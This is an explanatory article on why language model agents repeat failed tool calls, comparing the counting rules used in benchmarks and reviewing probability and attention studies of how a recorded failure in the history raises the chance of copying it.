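# Why language model agents get stuck repeating failed actions, and how the long tail of tool calls is measured

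## How a tool-using agent works and what counts as being stuck

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools. The model requests a web search, a shell command or a database query, receives the result, and chooses its next step. Sometimes an agent makes a call that fails, receives the error message and makes the same call again, in some runs dozens of times. Each repeat takes time and costs money, and an agent that uses up its allowed calls this way often finishes without an answer. Researchers have studied this problem by measuring the probabilities inside models, editing the records that agents work from, and counting repeated calls in benchmark runs. The counts are hard to compare because nearly every group defines a repeat differently.

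*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent repeating a failed search. The researchers asked Google's Gemini-3-Flash which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. They gave it a search tool that they had deliberately weakened to use only the top-ranked document. The model first searched for whether Schlesinger was a writer and film producer, and got an error. It then searched for the occupations of "director John Schlesinger" and got another error. It dropped the word "director" and failed a third time, then sent the third query again, word for word. The printed part of its reasoning before the fourth search includes "Initial searches for their occupations are underway" and doesn't mention an error.

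### The agent cycle

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for instance `shell` with the command `cat README.md`.
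3. If the model has written a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends both the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

The cycle ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit and stops the run. Codex keeps nothing on the server between queries, so the harness sends the whole history each time, and each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A long run can outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query. Before that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may omit details of earlier calls.

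When a tool call fails, this cycle continues as usual. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that the model receives the failure only as text in the history. After one failed call, the history contains both the error message and an exact copy of the call that caused it.

Some facts about language models bear on what happens next. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a call $c$ made of tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and a history $h$,

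$$\log p(c \mid h) = \sum_i \log p(c_i \mid h, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. A call becomes about 2.7 times as probable when its log-probability rises by 1 nat, and half as probable when it falls by 0.69 nats.

The harness's settings specify a decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same output. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs from the same prompt can differ. Greedy decoding alone does not explain loops, because each failure adds another call and another error to the history, which changes the input. A greedy agent repeats a failed call only if that call is still the most probable continuation of the longer history.

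Models also learn from examples in the context. If a prompt contains several solved problems in one format, the model tends to continue in that format, with no change to its weights. Developers use this deliberately. For example, Otani and colleagues put ten worked examples in each prompt. A history with five copies of a failed call looks somewhat like a list of examples, so it may encourage a sixth copy even while the error messages discourage one.

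### Useful retries and futile ones

Whether an agent should repeat a failed call depends on the error. Woo and colleagues consider it correct to repeat the same call after a transient failure, such as a dropped connection or a briefly unavailable server. If the call was faulty, for instance an edit command with an empty search string, the agent should retry with changed arguments. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user, because neither repeating nor rewording the call will help. Many errors are ambiguous. A missing file, for example, might call for another path, another command or a report to the user.

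Retrying can be unsafe even after a transient failure. A timeout does not show that the operation failed, since a database may have stored a record before the connection dropped, and a second call would then store it twice. Models also retry too little. When the researchers left a transient error in the tool's output, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

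Never repeating a call is therefore a poor definition of good behaviour. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, includes a prompt that instructs the agent to change a failed call before trying it again. This is sound advice for errors in the study such as a wrong number of arguments, a contact that does not exist or a read-only target. After a dropped connection, though, it would prevent the agent from retrying the same call, which is the obvious fix.

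Sometimes the purpose of a call is even to see it fail. A programmer fixing a bug runs the failing test to see how it fails, and runs it again after each change. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) concluded that a failed call is not in itself an anomaly, based on a pilot study of 30 Python bug-fixing tasks in which they sent the agent a reminder after failed calls. In one task, the testing library was missing, and the agent installed it when run without reminders. With reminders, it first tried to write alternative code and went back to the installation only after more failures.

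A series of calls to one tool is even weaker evidence of being stuck. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, counts failed runs with consecutive calls to the same tool but different arguments. These calls may be retries, but the agent may equally be moving to the next page of results or looking up several people in turn.

### The counting rules in use

An exact repeat is a call with the same tool and arguments as an earlier call in the same run, and anyone can identify one from the log. A loop is a set of repeated calls that give the agent no new information, and identifying one takes some judgement. Most of the rules below detect loops approximately, by adding conditions to the test for an exact repeat.

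Otani and colleagues count an agent as stuck on a task if it exactly repeats even one call anywhere in that task. This rule requires only the list of calls, but it also counts an agent as stuck when it successfully retries a call after a dropped connection.

Other groups require the repeats to be consecutive. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission defined repetitive action as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. They took this to mean that the agent was stuck and unable to process feedback. But the definition ignores the results of the calls, so meeting it doesn't show that an agent is stuck. In their example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times, which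 could have moved it forward three steps if the program was a maze.

Some evidence supports the threshold of three identical calls in a row. Yang and colleagues first set it at two. In their pilot, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro working without reminders reached that threshold only three times, and each time its next call was different. They raised the threshold to three to give the agent a chance to correct itself. Three cases is a very small sample, but the choice seems reasonable for a detector that interrupts the agent.

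Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, drop the requirement that repeats be consecutive and look at results instead. Let $a_t$ be the call at step $t$, $o_t$ the result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in whitespace and argument order. Step $t$ is a looping action if

$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t,$$

where the results must match byte for byte. One of their runs shows why the distance between calls matters. An agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It searched from row 3, column 0 and got that same cell back. Some turns of real work later, it ran the same search twice more without having marked the server, and got the same cell both times. The two later searches are looping actions. A rule that needs three identical calls in a row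 finds nothing here.

Checking for matching results is a close but imperfect way to identify a loop. It misses loops in which the error message includes the time of day, because the message differs on every attempt. It can also count a correct decision to retry as a looping action. If a server is down for a minute, for example, the first retry may return the same error as the original call.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, count repeated pairs of an action and the state observed before it, because repeating an action can be useful once the environment has changed. A step is a repeat if the agent has already executed the same action in the same observed state at least twice, so the first two executions are not counted. They worked mainly with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. In a simulated household,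 Jev had to put a chilled tomato in the microwave. It put the tomato in without chilling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. This cycle never contains the same action three times in a row, but it repeats the same state–action pairs.

All of these rules miss an agent that rewords its call slightly each time. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the similarity is at least 0.8 for the arguments and at least 0.9 for the results. The paper calls three or more consecutive near-duplicates at the end of a run a tail repetition loop. To compute the training reward, it instead looks for exact matches of the tool and normalised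 arguments, and ignores the result.

The agent framework OpenHands has a detector that can halt a running agent. According to OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* documentation, the detector looks for four identical pairs of action and observation, or three if the action ends in an error. It also looks for two pairs that alternate for six cycles. Two actions match only if the tool, the content and the agent's written thought are all the same. In the Schlesinger run, the reasoning changed before every search, so the detector might have missed even a long series of identical queries.

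### One run under the different rules

In a hypothetical run, a user asks an agent to put the current exchange rate into a price list, and the agent makes nine tool calls before the harness stops it.

| Call | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_rate("EUR/USD")` | error: connection dropped |
| 2 | `get_rate("EUR/USD")` | 1.08 |
| 3 | `write_file("prices.csv", "1.08")` | error: permission denied |
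| 4 | `write_file("prices.csv", "1.08")` | error: permission denied |
| 5 | `write_file("prices.csv", "1.08")` | error: permission denied |
| 6 | `search("who can edit the shared price list")` | no results |
| 7 | `search("who can edit the shared price list file")` | no results |
| 8 | `write_file("prices.csv", "1.08")` | error: permission denied |
| 9 | `write_file("prices.csv", "1.08")` | error: permission denied |

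Call 2 is a useful retry, while calls 4, 5, 8 and 9 are futile. Call 7 is technically a new attempt, but it adds one word to a seven-word query and returns nothing new. Suppose also that the agent writes the same thought before each attempt to write the file.

| Rule | Calls that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of any earlier call | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 5 |
| Identical to the call just before | 2, 4, 5, 9 | 4 |
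| Three or more identical calls in a row | 3 to 5 | 1 streak |
| Same call and same result as an earlier step | 4, 5, 8, 9 | 4 |
| State–action pair already executed twice | 5, 8, 9 | 3 |
| Near-duplicate in arguments and result | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| Four identical action–observation pairs in a row | none | 0 |
| Three identical action–error pairs in a row | 3 to 5 | 1 streak |

Exact repeats and near-duplicates both total five, but the lists differ by one call. The exact-repeat list includes the retry that worked, and the near-duplicate list has the reworded search instead (the two queries share seven of eight distinct words, a similarity of 0.875). Under the near-duplicate rule, the run also ends in a tail repetition loop, since calls 7, 8 and 9 all qualify.

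The count of three for state–action pairs assumes that the state consists of the exchange rate the agent has obtained and the contents of the file. Yu and colleagues adapt the state to each benchmark, and in one, a navigation game, it includes the environment's latest response. If the state here also included the latest result, only call 9 would count. Call 3 follows a result that gave an exchange rate and call 8 follows an empty search, so neither would match the other calls.

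The last two rows show that the OpenHands detector's result can depend on how the harness records "permission denied". If the harness records it as an error, the detector finds the agent stuck at call 5, but if the harness returns it as ordinary output, the threshold is four and the detector doesn't find the agent stuck.

Studies also differ in what they divide by. Chen and colleagues report the share of runs with at least one looping action, so this run would add one to their count, as would a run with forty looping actions. Yu and colleagues divide the number of repeated steps across all runs by the total number of steps, so a run of a hundred steps counts ten times as much as a run of ten. Two studies could therefore correctly report very different rates of repetition from the same logs.

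## Probability measurements: does a recorded failure make the same call more likely?

Counts of repeated calls show that agents get stuck, but not why. One possible cause is that the copy of the failed call in the history raises the probability of a repeat more than the error message lowers it. Researchers can test this without running an agent, by comparing the probability a model gives to a call before the attempt with the probability it gives to the same call once the failure is in the history.

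Esmail Gumaan made this comparison in *Feedback That Backfires*, published in August 2026, for six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All six were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to follow requests. In all six, the record of a failure made the failed call more likely on average. Later measurements suggest that this result depends a good deal on the choice of failed calls, and it may not hold in larger models.

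### Corrective gain

Each test item is an agent's run stopped just before a call. For example, if the agent needs Dana Bergmann's contact details, the correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Gumaan deliberately broke the correct call, for instance by renaming the argument to get `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, and ran it in a simulated office with twelve tools to get the error message. Other items had a missing argument, a misspelled tool name, a date written out in words or a person who did not exist. Because Gumaan constructed the failed calls instead of collecting each model's own mistakes, larger models did not face harder items than smaller ones. The drawback is that the models would rarely have written these calls themselves.

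Gumaan then supplied the failed call token by token and read off the probability that the model gave to each token, so no random sampling was involved. Let $c$ be the failed call, $h$ the history before the attempt and $e$ the error message. The corrective gain is

$$G = \log p(c \mid h) - \log p(c \mid h, c, e).$$

The gain is positive if the failed call became less likely and negative if it became more likely. Developers put errors in the history hoping for a positive gain.

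To separate the influence of the copy from that of the message, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral reply $n$, "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. The copying effect is the change that comes from having the call in the history with this neutral reply:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log p(c \mid h, c, n) - \log p(c \mid h).$$

The message effect is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply:

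$$\Delta_{\text{message}} = \log p(c \mid h, c, e) - \log p(c \mid h, c, n).$$

The two effects add up to the whole change, so $-G = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{message}}$.

With invented numbers, the log-probabilities for the Dana Bergmann item might look like this.

| History | Failed call | Correct call |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −20 | −6 |
| After the failed call and a neutral reply | −6 | not needed |
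| After the failed call and the error message | −4 | −2 |

The copying effect is −6 − (−20) = 14 nats and the message effect is −4 − (−6) = 2 nats, so the gain is −16 nats. The failed call has become about nine million times as probable, but its probability has only risen from two in a billion to 1.8%, while the correct call now has a probability of 13.5%. A model can therefore have a very negative gain and still probably not repeat the call.

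### Results for tool calls and programs

The table gives the mean results for tool calls. The "share among four" is the probability of the failed call divided by the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column gives the percentage of items on which greedy decoding would exactly reproduce the failed call after the failure. This percentage was zero for every model before the attempt.

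| Model | Gain (nats) | Copying effect | Message effect | Share among four, before and after | Greedy repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
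| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
| Mean | −17.38 | 14.50 | 2.84 | 0.06, 0.54 | 19% |

(For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two effects don't quite add up to the gain, perhaps because some items lack one of the measurements.)

The gain was negative on every item for four of the models, and on 94% of items for Qwen3-0.6B and 90% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the rise does not come from a few extreme items. Copying accounts for 14.50 of the 17.38 nats, or 83%.

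The greedy repeats are closest to what an agent would do, and they vary more across models. The average of 19% comes almost entirely from the SmolLM2 family, and the other three models average 1%. The gain also doesn't predict which models repeat. SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B have the same mean gain, but the first repeats the failed call on 27% of items and the second on 3%. Qwen3-0.6B has the second-largest rise in the table and never repeats the call.

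The calculation behind the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 includes only four candidate calls. A model may well write something else, such as a fifth call or a sentence of prose, so 0.54 does not mean that it repeats the call 54% of the time.

Gumaan repeated the measurement on program repair with three of the models. The "call" was a short Python function that Gumaan had broken with a single edit, such as a flipped comparison or a missing return statement, and the error came from running the function's tests in the Python interpreter. The mean gain was −73.55 nats. The programs are about five times as long as the tool calls, but the gain per token is near −1 nat in both settings, which makes each token about 2.8 times as probable on average. This agreement is decent evidence that the effect does not come from the wording of Gumaan's own error messages.

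The message effect is small, and on tool calls it has the wrong sign. Replacing "Call recorded." with an error made the failed call slightly more likely, which Gumaan attributes to error messages often naming the tool and the faulty argument again. In program repair, the error made the broken program slightly less likely. On tool calls, the models also barely distinguished between a call that had worked and one that had not. Gumaan paired the same failed call with a false report of success and found that, averaged over the six models, the call was 0.8 nats more likely after the true error than after the false success.

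*Feedback That Backfires* concludes that the problem lies in the harness and not in the model's grasp of error messages. Blaming the harness is reasonable, since a harness that leaves out the copied call removes most of the effect, but ruling out the model's grasp of error messages seems too strong. A model that used error messages well would show a large negative message effect, which could cancel the copying effect, and none of the six models shows one on tool calls. The result requires both strong copying and poor use of the message.

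### Changing how the failure is recorded

If the copied text causes the repetition, removing it should make a repeat much less likely, while rewording the error should have little effect. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows the change in the log-probability of the failed call compared with the ordinary record. Positive numbers mean a repeat became more likely.

| Change to the record | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Mean |
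|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest error text | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.28 |
| Longest error text, with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Error text quotes the failed call | +1.31 | +0.10 | +0.71 |
| Failure moved before earlier successful calls | −0.94 | −0.82 | −0.88 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.16 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| The call fails twice | +3.06 | +3.61 | +3.33 |
| The call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 | +4.03 |
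| A different wrong call fails instead | −15.71 | −11.71 | −13.71 |
| Description of the failure replaces the call | −21.68 | −11.05 | −16.37 |
| Only "[attempt 1 failed]" replaces the call | −24.23 | −13.01 | −18.62 |

The length of the error text made no clear difference. Even for the longest version, which named the argument the model should have used, the interval around the mean includes zero. The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect either, and it did not clearly reduce repetition in the study's free-running agent trials. Quoting the call in the error message, as Python's error reports often do with a line of code, made a repeat more likely on average. However, this effect is clear only for SmolLM2-135M, since the interval for Qwen2.5-0.5B includes zero.

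Further failures of the same call raised its probability again, but on these items most of the increase came with the first failure. For these two models, the first failure added about 19 nats to the call's log-probability on average, the second added 3.3 and the third 0.7. Some levelling off is unavoidable because a log-probability cannot rise above zero.

Removing the text of the call from the record produced by far the largest changes. In the version with a description, the harness replaced the call with a line that named the tool and the kind of error but left out the arguments. Across all six models, this removed 76% of the rise in log-probability, and greedy decoding then reproduced the failed call on at most 2% of items. The bare marker, which contains no diagnosis, lowered the probability slightly more, so the quality of Gumaan's descriptions cannot explain the drop. However, an agent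 that sees only the marker has also lost the information it needs to write a better call.

### Does copying raise every similar call?

Even if a recorded failure makes the same call more likely, the agent may be no more likely to choose wrongly. Most wrong calls in the test differ from the correct one by a single argument or name. If copying from the history raises the probability of every call that resembles the recorded one, the correct call should become more likely too.

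The correct call did benefit, by 4.30 nats on average. But the failed call gained four times as much. The quantity that matters for the choice between them is the difference

$$m = \log p(\text{correct call}) - \log p(\text{failed call}),$$

which an equal rise in both would leave unchanged. It fell by 13.12 nats on average, and it fell for all six models.

The control with a different wrong call gives a second estimate. Gumaan replaced the original failed call in the history with another faulty version of the same correct call, along with its own error message, and then scored the original. Its log-probability was 13.71 nats lower than with the ordinary record. The ordinary record had raised it by about 19 nats in these two models, so roughly 5 nats of the rise remained even though the exact call had never appeared in the history. Perhaps a quarter of the effect is therefore general, meaning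 it doesn't depend on the exact call being recorded, and the rest is specific to the text that the harness wrote down. The control probably overstates the general part, because the other wrong call shares most of its tokens with the one being scored. A failed call to an unrelated tool would have been a cleaner comparison.

These results don't show that the failed call becomes more likely than the correct one. In Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the failed call's share of the probability among the four candidates stayed at or below 0.30. Copying narrowed the correct call's lead in both models, but greedy decoding never repeated the failed call.

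### Induction heads and self-reinforcing repetition

*Feedback That Backfires* measures probabilities only, and takes its account of the mechanism from two older lines of work.

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information forward from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to continue a pattern. A head in an early layer attaches to each token some information about the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, B becomes more likely. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that the heads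 cannot rely on phrases memorised in training. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated, and if its output makes that token more likely.

This rule applies to a failed call one token at a time. Once the model has written `find_contact(`, the history contains an earlier `find_contact(` followed by `contact_name`, so an induction head would favour `contact_name` again. Copying also makes the correct call more likely over the opening tokens that the two calls share, but it favours the failed call at the token where they differ. This would explain why the probability of both calls rose in Gumaan's measurements and that of the failed call rose much more. This explanation is an inference, because Gumaan did not examine the attention heads.

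Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence only for small models, which became much worse at using their context when the researchers disabled their induction heads. For large models, they had only a correlation between the appearance of induction heads during training and a sudden improvement in the use of context at the same time.

The other line of work looks at language models that repeat the same sentence when they write freely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that each repetition in the context raises the probability of the next. If a sentence was likely to begin with, its probability levels off at a high value after a few repetitions. Gumaan's results for two and three failures have a similar shape, with the probability of the call rising even though an error message followed every copy.

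Larger models also have heads that match and copy earlier patterns. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports them in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) finds that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B attend strongly to the token that would continue a repeated pattern, some of them almost perfectly. So the ability to copy persists at the sizes people use for agents, but it may not determine the next tool call, because a larger model also has more mechanisms that could override it.

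Induction heads probably aren't the whole mechanism either. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares them with individual neurons that become active during repetition. The two occur in similar layers in Gemma-2B, but there is no clear match between their layers in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), describes evidence that these neurons often act after induction heads and amplify the copying signal.

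*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways of getting Pythia models to produce the same repeated text. The repetition either arose by itself after an ordinary sentence or followed two copies of the text that the researchers had placed in the prompt. In both cases the probability of continuing the repetition rose with each cycle, but partly different attention heads were responsible. When the prompt already contained the copies, some heads counteracted the repetition, and these heads grew more numerous and stronger with each cycle. A recorded tool call is more like this second case. If agents' models contain such heads, differences in their strength may partly explain why some models escape repetition and others don't, though none of the studies in this group tested that on tool calls.

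*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports behaviour similar to the copying effect. Models saw a short history of 2 to 10 earlier choices with their rewards and had to choose again. They tended to pick the most frequent action in the history, even when another action there had earned a higher reward. Reinforcement learning on the task reduced this tendency in a model of 2 billion parameters but did not remove it.

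### Calls the model wanted to make

Greedy decoding never produced Gumaan's test calls before the attempt, so each item measures what happens after the failure of a call that the model was not going to make. This affects how to read the results, because in a real run with greedy decoding, the failed call was the model's top choice.

In a follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (October 2026) examined this difference using Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When a move failed, the harness recorded a message such as "Illegal move: that column is already full" and asked for another move. Gumaan tested eight models, the original six plus two more Qwen models, all with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

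With constructed failures like those in the first study, the mean gain was −1.38 nats per token, again almost entirely from copying. But the gain varied more across models than it had on tool calls. It was clearly negative in four of the eight models. Qwen3-0.6B, at −5.45, strongly lowered the mean, while Llama-3.2-1B had a positive gain of 0.66. The mean was −1.61 for illegal moves and −0.39 for moves that were legal but lost the game, though the interval for the latter includes zero.

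When Gumaan instead used bad moves that ranked among a model's own top three, the gain changed from negative to +1.34. The table groups the items by the probability the model gave the move before trying it. The percentages show how often greedy decoding chose the move.

| Probability before the attempt | Gain per token (nats) | Before the attempt | After the ordinary record | After a description without the move |
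|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | −2.62 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | +1.68 | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Recording a failure raised the probability of moves that had been unlikely and lowered the probability of those that had been likely. Two moves that differed by 1 nat per token before the attempt differed by only 0.18 nats per token on average once each had appeared in the history as a failure.

Some of this flattening may be a statistical artefact. The probability before the attempt is part of the gain, so any disturbance of the context would make extreme values look more moderate afterwards. Comparing different records avoids this problem at least partly. A neutral reply flattened the preferences nearly as much as the failure message did, with a slope of 0.24, while a description that left out the move preserved most of them, with a slope of 0.75. The flattening therefore seems to come from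 the move's text being in the history. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it calls for some caution, but the difference between the records is large.

In the games, the plausible moves were the ones that became less likely after failing, which also contradicts the August study's expectation that the effect would be most dangerous when the failed call was already plausible. Greedy decoding still repeated 38% of the moves that had started with a probability above 30%. This suggests that an agent may get stuck because its first failure makes the call less likely, but not by enough to stop it from being the most likely choice.

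The mean gain of −17.38 nats is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves just after making its own mistake. It is a better guide for mistakes that enter the history from elsewhere, or for calls that the model sampled despite their low probability. Gumaan has not yet repeated the analysis by initial probability on tool calls, which are longer and could give different results.

The other manipulations mostly carried over to the games. In all three models that Gumaan tested this way, quoting the failed move in the message raised its probability by 0.78 nats, and recording the failure twice raised it by 1.68 nats. Once again, an instruction not to repeat moves had no effect. Replacing the move with a description removed 76% of the rise on average, the same share as for tool calls, but had the opposite effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

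The follow-up also includes results that suggest where the effect comes from. Gumaan ran identical items on five versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The gain was already −0.52 nats per token in the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and training on example conversations changed it little. The biggest improvement came with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage the gain was −0.12, with an interval that includes zero. The improvement came from weaker copying. The model did not learn to make better use of the failure message, since the message effect got worse, rising from 0.03 to 0.35 nats per token. This fits the idea that models learn to copy from ordinary text and that later training partly reduces the copying, but results from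 a single family of 1-billion-parameter models don't establish whether preference training does this in general.

### Larger models

All of Gumaan's models are much smaller than the ones companies use for agents. Within the SmolLM2 family, the rise on tool calls shrank from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 at 1.7 billion. A straight line fitted to all six models, with the rise plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, falls by 9.51 nats for each tenfold increase in size and reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters.

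*Feedback That Backfires* gives this figure mainly to warn against treating it as the size at which the problem goes away. When Gumaan left out one model at a time and refitted the line, the crossing point moved between 20 and 79 billion parameters. The largest model tested has less than a twentieth of the parameters at the estimated crossing, so the extrapolation spans a wider range of sizes than the data. The gain also doesn't rise consistently with size, as Qwen3-0.6B has a more negative gain than the smaller SmolLM2-360M. SmolLM2 is the only family with more than one size in the tool-call test, so differences between models from different families may reflect their training data as much as their size. The trend with size comes from the copying effect, while the message effect stays between 2 and 4 nats throughout. If larger models make real use of error messages, the gain would turn positive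 at a much smaller size than the line suggests.

Woo and colleagues came closest to testing this in larger models, calculating the corrective gain as an exploratory measure in an appendix to their study of error recovery. The average gain was positive in both of their groups of models, at +0.45 nats per token for models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and +0.52 for models of 27 to 70 billion. This means each token of the failed call became, on average, roughly 0.6 times as probable as before. The failed call became more likely on about 12% of items. They could not score the two Gemma 4 models, whose prompt format places the tool's result in the same turn as the call.

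This counts against the extrapolation, which predicts a gain of about −6 nats for a whole call at 8 billion parameters. Most of the models in the smaller group are around that size or slightly larger. But it does not prove that size made the difference, because Woo and colleagues used their own items, whereas Gumaan deliberately broke correct calls. One of Woo and colleagues' three kinds of error was a transient failure, in which the failed call was also the correct one. The models probably gave such calls a high probability from the start, and in the games even very small models showed a positive gain for moves they favoured. Separating the effect of size from that of the items would require running Gumaan's broken calls on large models, or Woo and colleagues' items on small ones. Gumaan planned a check at 7 billion parameters for the games, but the free graphics processor used for the study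 did not have enough memory.

The same items show that a positive gain is desirable only when the call itself was faulty. After a transient failure, the agent should repeat its call, so becoming less inclined to do so makes it more likely to be wrong. This agrees with the earlier finding of Woo and colleagues that most of their models retried too rarely after transient failures. Averaging the gain over both kinds of error hides this difference.

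The published replications are also limited. Before starting on the games, Gumaan reran 100 of the original tool-call items on SmolLM2-135M and obtained the same gain of −23.92 nats on two different machines. This rules out a numerical accident, but the author, items and scoring code were the same. The exploratory result from Woo and colleagues is independent and in the opposite direction.

Evidence from reasoning tasks suggests that larger models are still influenced by their own recorded mistakes, even if they rarely copy them word for word. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including proprietary ones, on eight tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure to the old ones. Feedback from outside the model did not eliminate the effect. A measure that scores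 only the exact text of a failed call would miss this influence.

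## Attention studies and planted errors in larger models

A history full of an agent's own output could make its later actions worse in several ways. The agent might copy a failed call word for word. It might imitate a style of action, such as repeating a fruitless kind of search with new keywords. Or it might make more mistakes in general, including new ones unrelated to the old. Evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the others, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, a harness that blocks exact repeats would stop only the copying.

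Researchers have found some evidence for each of them in models above 2 billion parameters. Most of it comes from experiments with planted errors, and in one such experiment the harm disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

### Imitating earlier actions

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the term "conversational inertia" for agents' tendency to imitate their own earlier responses as if these were worked examples. Their first evidence comes from attention weights. When a model writes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far and takes more information from those with larger weights. Heat maps of these weights showed diagonal lines, meaning that each token of a new response drew heavily on tokens at around the same position in earlier responses. For example, the fifth token drew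 heavily on tokens around the fifth position.

To put a number on this, the researchers passed a run through the model once, took the attention weights from the final layer and averaged them over all heads. Let $A_i(k,j)$ be the averaged weight that token $i$ of the current response gives to token $j$ of earlier response $k$. For a response of $n$ tokens, the diagonal attention is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sum_{k}\,\sum_{|j-i|\le 5} A_i(k,j).$$

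The band of five tokens on either side allows for small differences in wording. Over eight test environments, $D$ averaged 0.0205 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0154 for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 2% of all attention. This is 23% and 22% of the attention each model gave to its earlier responses. An 11-token band covers 22% of a 50-token response, so it would receive about that share even if the model spread its attention evenly. The even share would be smaller in longer responses. Whether the averages show a diagonal therefore depends on response length, so the heat maps are better evidence of one.

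Wan and colleagues also compared three ways of keeping the history. A full history keeps the earlier rounds, a windowed history keeps only the last six, and a periodically cleared history grows to 12 rounds before the harness deletes all but the latest one. The environments included a maze, a simulated household, an online shop and a sliding-block puzzle. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

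| Model | Full history | Windowed | Periodically cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

A full history contains everything in the shorter ones, so missing information can't explain its lower scores. Length alone can't fully explain the results either, because the windowed and cleared histories both average about six rounds, yet Qwen3-8B scored four points higher with clearing. Wan and colleagues argue that clearing interrupts a pattern, whereas a sliding window always holds the last six actions, so an agent in a loop always sees recent examples of the loop. Qwen3-8B's average fell to 62.1 when the harness kept six rounds at each clearing instead of one, which fits this explanation. In one household task, the agent repeated an "exit" action after an unexpected result until the harness cleared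 its history.

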